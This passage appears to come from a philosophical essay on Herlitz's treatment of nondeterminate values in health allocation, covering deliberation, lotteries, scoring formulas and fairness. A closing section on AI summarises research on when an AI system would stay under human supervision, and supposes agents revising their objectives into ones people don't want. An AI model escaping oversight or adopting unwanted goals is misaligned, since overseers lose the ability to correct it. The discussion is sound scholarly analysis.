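Solidarity with the weak can pass if it means giving more weight to need. Suppose citizens decide that each 0.1 on the needs score is worth 10,000 QALYs. B's lead of 0.2 over A-prime is then worth 20,000 QALYs, more than the 10,001 by which it trails, so they choose B. A-prime still ranks above A, as it would under any weighting that gives health some value.

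But citizens might understand solidarity as spending money in poor districts. If A-prime gains its extra QALY by moving a clinic out of a poor district, this criterion could rank A first, B second and A-prime last. The service would then choose A if only A and B were available, but with all three available it would discard A and choose B. A commitment to solidarity would then have the same fault as environmental friendliness.

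Transparent technocracy is harder to reconcile with the condition. If it means preferring programmes whose results are easy to measure and publish, it has no particular connection with health or need, and it can reverse rankings based on them. If it means adopting a published formula, whether it meets the condition depends on the formula.

Herlitz discusses a commitment to maximise QALYs, which he thinks would have to be based on simplicity, transparency and usability. He finds it unattractive but possible. If applied to all options, it would rank 30,000 QALYs with a needs score of 0.5 above 29,999 with a score of 0.9, which would surely reverse a primary verdict. It does better when applied only to the options that survive the first step, as Herlitz proposes. Suppose any fixed rate of exchange between QALYs and need is permissible within a certain range. The surviving option with the most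 QALYs is then the best option at the permissible rate least favourable to need, so the commitment amounts to adopting that rate. This equivalence may not hold if the service adds a third value, such as equality, as Herlitz thinks a fuller theory should.

Deliberation therefore leads to consistent decisions only if the participants are told to choose a lasting way of weighing the primary values, and not to settle each case on whatever grounds persuade them at the time.

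A philosopher who proposed an exact weighting could also satisfy the consistency condition without consulting anyone. Herlitz replies in the 2024 article that this would impose one weighting on every society, while a public process lets each society choose its own. This is a good reason to involve the public, but it rests on the value of self-government, and consistency gives no independent support for involving them.

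### Eyal's case against deliberation

In *Incommensurability and democratic deliberation in bioethics*, Eyal (2024) names Herlitz, Daniels, Chang and Martijn Boot as philosophers who recommend democratic deliberation for choices of this kind. The two main grounds he finds are that deliberation can produce a definite answer where reason alone does not, and that it can protect a policy's legitimacy by treating even the patients who lose out with respect. Eyal argues that neither ground justifies democratic deliberation on health policy.

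Eyal (2026), in *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation*, develops a practical objection concerning citizens' juries and assemblies. Organisers of these forums select members of the public at random, inform them about a policy, and have them discuss it and vote. The forums are expensive, so they stay small. France's convention on climate had 150 members and cost over €6 million, and a pilot assembly meant to represent 26 million Australians had 23 members. Eyal thinks such numbers are far too small to reveal what a whole population would think after deliberating.

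A vote among 150 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, even before allowing for the many who decline to take part. Eyal suggests that a simple yes-or-no question might need several thousand participants. That is a strict standard, since opinion polls often use about a thousand and accept a margin of three points. But he also observes that supporters recommend deliberation for questions on which people disagree, where an error of eight points could easily reverse the result.

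One of his examples is less persuasive. An assembly in British Columbia deliberated for eleven months and recommended a new electoral system, which failed in a referendum because it fell short of the 60 per cent threshold the government had set. Nearly 58 per cent of voters supported it, so the assembly had not misjudged what most voters wanted.

Eyal cites Herlitz and Sadek in discussing whether deliberation is a good way to decide when collective preferences are intransitive or otherwise don't settle the choice. He asks whether lawyers, political representatives or a demonstrably impartial AI system could find a compromise faster. He doubts that a small forum can tell which compromise the whole population would recommend.

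Herlitz could reply that the participants are creating a reason rather than reporting an opinion the public already holds, in which case a small sample could not misrepresent that opinion. But it is then unclear why a commitment made by 150 people should bind everyone else. Eyal accepts that a community could authorise a forum to decide for it, but points out that it could equally authorise the toss of an uneven coin. On his view, a decision's authority would come from the community's authorisation, and the quality of the discussion would add little.

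This objection applies less to the 2023 version of Herlitz's theory, which allows the whole electorate to make the commitment. The commitment is also needed only occasionally, because his condition on secondary criteria calls for one lasting ranking. A referendum on how much weight to give the worst off would not require a new forum for every drug. It is unclear whether enough voters would take part in the debate that Herlitz requires.

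Saunders (2026), in *How Bioethicists Can Contribute to Democratic Deliberation*, notes that referendums and randomly chosen forums both exclude people without a vote, such as children and future generations. He suggests that bioethicists could object on their behalf, as one of the checks democracies place on majorities. Herlitz's first step gives these groups only limited protection, because the options that survive it may treat them very differently.

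### Deciding by lottery

Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson (2025), in *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources*, propose leaving some choices between expensive drugs for rare diseases to chance. One drug might treat a severe condition in adults, with uncertain effects. Another might treat a somewhat less severe condition in children, with more certain effects, but there might be too few diagnostic tests. A fund that can afford only one of them may have no decisive reason to choose either.

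On their account, a lottery is permissible when a good is scarce and substantive principles do not determine who should get it. It is required when fairness also demands an impartial selection. They apply this to patients as well as drugs. If twenty patients qualify for a drug and the clinic can treat fifteen, it might find that ten clearly come first and then draw lots for the remaining five places.

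Bond and colleagues cite Herlitz's 2023 paper for its diagnosis that some options may be on a par for a service with more than one value, but they do not adopt or discuss his remedy. The two proposals are partly compatible. If citizens had made a commitment that ranked the two drugs, there would be a reason to choose one of them, and the case for a lottery would no longer hold. Since Herlitz thinks that societies have not made such commitments, his account allows for lotteries until they do.

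A lottery is more impartial than a vote on weightings because it excludes every reason for favouring one patient over another, including prejudice and conflicts of interest. Voters could still favour the diseases they fear for themselves. But with a lottery, the service can only tell losing patients how it chose the entrants. It cannot give them a reason why someone else won, and Bond and colleagues call this partial accountability. A collective commitment would supply that reason, though the losers might not find the decision any easier to accept.

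Lotteries also do fairly well on consistency. A draw among the determinately maximal options respects contraction consistency, because any option that could win from a longer list could also win from a shorter list that still includes it. But officials who hold separate draws may choose different options.

The usual alternative to a lottery is first come, first served. Bond and colleagues object that a drug's place in the queue depends partly on how quickly its manufacturer developed it, and a patient's place may depend on wealth, transport or child care. They acknowledge that in surveys the public regards a queue as fairer than a lottery. A queue also gives priority to those who have waited longest. If funding continues, everyone in it is eventually treated, although perhaps too late, whereas someone who enters a lottery every year might never win.

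Bond and colleagues doubt that many cases will be indeterminate, which makes a lottery easier to accept for the few drugs left undecided at the end of a fund's year. But if Herlitz is right that hard cases outnumber easy ones in large budgets, lotteries would decide much of a country's health spending, and voters would probably want a say in it.

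## Scoring rules and automated decisions

A health service could avoid both votes and lotteries by adopting a formula that gives every patient a score. Herlitz thinks this is dangerous when the values behind the formula do not rank every pair of patients. In his paper on need, he argues that even if a doctor may treat Anna before Ben, it does not follow that a service may adopt a rule that always puts people like Anna first. He goes further in his 2023 paper on health budgets, warning that repeated use of such a rule can build discrimination into the service. The losers might be a social class, an ethnic or religious group, one sex, or people with a certain kind of illness, and nobody may know in advance which.

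### An unjustified preference, repeated

Herlitz does not calculate how little it takes to produce such a pattern, but his figures for Anna and Ben make the calculation easy. If a patient's score is capacity to benefit plus *w* times health shortfall, Anna scores 20 + 20*w* and Ben scores 5 + 50*w*. They tie, as before, when *w* is 0.5.

| Weight on shortfall | Anna's score | Ben's score | Who comes first |
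|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 29.8 | 29.5 | Anna |
| 0.50 | 30.0 | 30.0 | Neither |
| 0.51 | 30.2 | 30.5 | Ben |

If the service ranks a thousand such pairs, the patient like Anna comes first in every pair with a weight of 0.49, and the patient like Ben does with a weight of 0.51. If their needs are nondeterminate, those needs don't justify choosing one weight over the other.

It is less clear why the pattern is wrong. Each of the thousand choices is permissible as far as need goes, and someone could say that together they make a permissible policy. Herlitz can reply that people like Ben never come first, although their claims are no weaker. But his own remedy requires officials to use one complete ranking every time, so either people like Anna or people like Ben would still always come first.

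So his objection must be that nothing justifies the weight. An analyst might pick 0.49 only because the formula needed a number. On Herlitz's account, citizens who commit themselves to 0.49 create a reason for it. Ben may still doubt that other people's commitment gives him a reason to accept a place behind Anna.

The alternative is to leave such choices to officials, whose prejudices already worried Herlitz in his paper on need. In *Cost-Effectiveness, Incompleteness, and Discrimination*, Herlitz (2022) compares two outcomes for a thousand people. They each live either 20 years in full health, a total of 20,000 QALYs, or 28 years in poorer health, a total of 19,600. A rule that maximises QALYs always selects the first outcome, even though people live 8,000 more years in total under the second. If the right standard does not rank the two, officials must choose, and Herlitz suggests adjusting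 the standard or giving them guidelines against discrimination.

The danger from a formula is easier to detect than the danger from a biased official. Anyone who knows the weight in a formula can work out who loses by it, whereas an official's bias may show only as a pattern across many decisions. But a formula can affect everyone in the country, rather than only the patients one official deals with.

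### Cost-effectiveness without a single scale

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares a treatment's cost with its benefit. It usually expresses the benefit as a single number of QALYs, and since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, it ranks every pair of benefits. In his 2025 paper, Herlitz argues that it must therefore misdescribe benefits whose values are nondeterminate. He applies the small-improvement argument here too. If curing some number of headaches were exactly as good as saving a life, then curing them and saving a dollar would be better than saving the life.

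One response is to report different kinds of benefit separately. Herlitz imagines two medical technologies. P gives patients ten more years of life and improves their quality of life by 0.2 for eight years, which is worth 1.6 QALYs. Q gives them eight more years and an improvement of 0.5 for eight years, which is worth 4. On a single scale, Q scores higher, with 12 QALYs to P's 11.6. When the benefits are reported separately, P is better for length of life and Q for quality, so neither is better overall. An analyst can still reject a version of Q that costs the same but adds only seven years.

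Some agencies, such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, ask whether a medicine is effective enough, not whether it is the best available. For them, Herlitz suggests a rule that would approve a medicine if $30,000 bought either one more year of life or quality-of-life improvements worth 1.5. The rule needs more work, because it would reject a medicine that provided 0.9 of a year and improvements worth 1.4 but approve one that provided one year and no improvement. The first medicine is better unless a year of life counts for at least fourteen times as much as a quality-of-life improvement worth 1.

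Separate reporting also brings back the problem of the two officials who each choose permissibly but together achieve less than they could have. Herlitz now calls this value leakage. He points out that if each pair of choices wastes $10, a thousand pairs waste $10,000.

The other response is to keep a single scale but choose one that is an admissible precisification of the value of health. The scale must rank paraplegia as worse than a headache, for example, and a longer illness as worse than a shorter one. Such a scale prevents leakage and works with standard decision theory. Herlitz objects that it favours one benefit over another only because the method requires a ranking. Many admissible scales also conflict with one another, and the values give no basis for choosing among them. Better surveys can correct errors in measuring people's health, but they cannot make a complete ranking accurate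 if the values don't determine one.

Herlitz finds both responses unappealing and does not choose between them. His criticism of the second is surprising, since his own remedy for inconsistent choices is to adopt such a ranking. The 2025 paper doesn't discuss whether a public commitment could select the scale. If it could, the choice of scale would no longer be arbitrary, but the scale would still misstate how the benefits compare. This error matters less if the service presents the score as a rule for choosing rather than as a measure of how much good each treatment does.

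### Herlitz on predictions

A computer program can apply one formula to far more people than any official could. Herlitz has written about such automated decisions, but mainly about a different problem. In *Predictive fairness* (2022), he discusses methods that predict, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend. Normally, such a method either is right more often about one group than another or systematically gives higher probabilities to one group's members, even among people with the same outcome.

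He proposes three principles in response. A method is better overall if it is better on one dimension of fairness and worse on none. Decision-makers should tell the affected community about unintended differences between groups. A method that does relatively more for a worse-off group is preferable to one that does relatively more for a better-off group.

Using the first principle to discard methods and the last to choose among the rest would resemble a two-step model. But Herlitz does not mention nondeterminacy in his abstract, and *Predictive Fairness* cites none of his papers on it. The procedure could also go wrong in the same way as the choice of wine. A method can narrow the gap between groups by doing worse for both, so a preference for helping the worse-off group might reverse a judgment based on the first principle.

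Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, illustrate the conflict with an algorithm that grades papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. In both groups, two-thirds of the As it awards are correct, as are two-thirds of the Bs. Yet 200 of the 201 Muslims whose papers deserve an A receive one, compared with only 2 of the 102 Buddhists whose papers do.

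Their principle is that equally deserving people should have the same expected benefit, whichever social group they belong to. They count anything that justifies unequal outcomes, including need, as desert. Suppose a city gives cash to children it predicts would otherwise leave school early. The children who really would leave should have the same chance of receiving it whatever their race, and it isn't enough for the predictions to be equally reliable for each race. But if a company advises amateurs on whether they can safely drive a racing car, and the only benefit at issue is survival, the advice should be equally reliable for each group.

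For simplicity, Loi and his co-authors assume that any two people are equally deserving or that one is more deserving, which excludes nondeterminacy. The formula that weights shortfall at 0.49 would therefore pass their test if it measured need accurately, because people with the same shortfall and capacity to benefit would get the same score. If schizophrenia were more common in one ethnic group, that group would lose more often because of an arbitrary weight, and the test would not detect it.

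### Two papers on AI and hard choices

Herlitz does not appear to have applied two-step models to AI in print. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) comes closer to the subject, but cites Herlitz's 2022 chapter only in a list of works that accept incommensurability. Wang argues that current AI agents can neither recognise nor resolve nondeterminate choices.

The first claim concerns agents that optimise for several objectives. For example, the planning software in a self-driving car may combine safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one weighted score and pick the path with the best score. Engineers adjust the weights in tests, and nobody claims that the results are a defensible ethical judgement about risk. Because the scores rank every pair of paths, the software cannot represent two paths as nondeterminate.

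Some systems instead list the Pareto front, the set of options that no rival beats on all objectives. Wang describes a study of rules for allocating donated livers. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies and compared deaths, travel distances and regional differences in access. They identified the policies on the front and left the choice among them to policymakers. But a Pareto front does not show which choices are hard. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on a Pareto front, since each is better in some respect, yet the choice between them is easy.

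Wang tentatively proposes giving an agent several reward models, each with a slightly different set of permissible weights. The agent prefers an option if every model ranks it highest, and treats the choice as hard if the rankings conflict. The rankings would often still conflict after a small improvement to one option, as the small-improvement argument requires. Wang has not tested the proposal.

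Wang treats large language models separately, because they can describe a choice as hard. Wang holds that they only play the role of a decision-maker by predicting text, and that the objectives at stake are not their own. This is a weak reason for leaving out models that act on their answers. If a model books a flight to Lisbon, it has settled the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, whether or not the objectives are its own.

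Wang's second claim is that AI agents could not resolve a hard choice even if they recognised one. Wang's definition of resolving a hard choice requires an agent to form a preference through deliberation, and no known technology lets AI agents revise their objectives as people do. An agent that could revise its objectives might also adopt ones that people don't want. Wang considers having the agent ask a human or pick at random instead, but a self-driving car often has no time to ask, and random choice is not always appropriate.

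Herlitz's work suggests that people could instead settle the weights in advance. After public debate, a transport authority could decide how to trade speed against risk, and the car could then apply that decision in a fraction of a second. Wang would probably say, correctly, that the car has still not resolved anything. But on Herlitz's account it doesn't need to, because the public has already supplied the reason for the choice.

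Developers often teach a model what people want by showing people two answers, asking which is better, and training a reward model on the replies. People usually have to pick one even if they find the answers incomparable. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone in this position will appear irrational to the system, because she may choose at random and reverse her choice when she sees the same pair again.

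This matters for human control. In their model, a system always has reason to leave decisions to a fully rational human. If the human seems less than fully rational, the system will remain under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants. Benavoli and his co-authors conclude that designers must stop assuming that people can rank every pair. Forced choice resembles what Herlitz calls imposing determinacy, though they don't name him where they set out this problem.

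One remedy is to let people answer that two options are incomparable. Wang doubts that this would work for a large population, because few people can reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. Developers could partly solve this problem by slightly improving one answer and asking again, as in the small-improvement argument. An indifferent person should now choose the improved answer, but a person who was unsure might still have no preference, just like someone who found the two incomparable.

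### What a two-step procedure would ask of a system

Neither Herlitz nor Wang says what a two-step procedure would require of an automated system. The following requirements are an inference from Herlitz's conditions on secondary criteria.

First, the system would have to report the options that remain undefeated. A Pareto front would include too many. If three job candidates scored (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two qualities, it would keep the third, who is not the best on any weighting. A set of reward models like Wang's would exclude that candidate, but it could also exclude too many options if it contained too few weightings. If the third candidate had scored (6, 6) instead, she would be the best on equal weights, but two models that each put 90 per cent of the weight on a different quality would not select her.

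Suppose the permissible weights on shortfall run from 0.4 to 0.6. A patient with Ben's shortfall ranks above Anna on every permissible weight if treatment would give him more than 8 QALYs, and below her on every one if it would give him less than 2. Ben himself would gain 5, so the system should report that neither patient is defeated.

It would then apply one fixed and admissible secondary criterion. At a weight of 0.55, for example, Ben scores 32.5 and Anna 31, so Ben comes first. Any fixed weight within the range is admissible, because it cannot reverse a ranking on which all the permissible weights agree. Developers would find this harder to guarantee for a reward model trained on examples, and would have to test the model on many pairs whose ranking is not in doubt. A language model told to balance need and benefit afresh in each case might not apply a stable weight. A system that kept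 learning from feedback could also change its weight unnoticed, which would bring back the inconsistency between officials who choose separately.

Finally, the system's operators would have to say who chose the criterion and on what authority. A traveller can choose the criterion for their own holiday, but on Herlitz's account a health service needs a public commitment, which the engineers who tune the software could not supply. The operators should also record which patients would have lost under every permissible weight and which lost only because of the weight chosen. If they compared these records across social groups, they could see whom the chosen weight disadvantages, which Herlitz fears nobody will know in advance.
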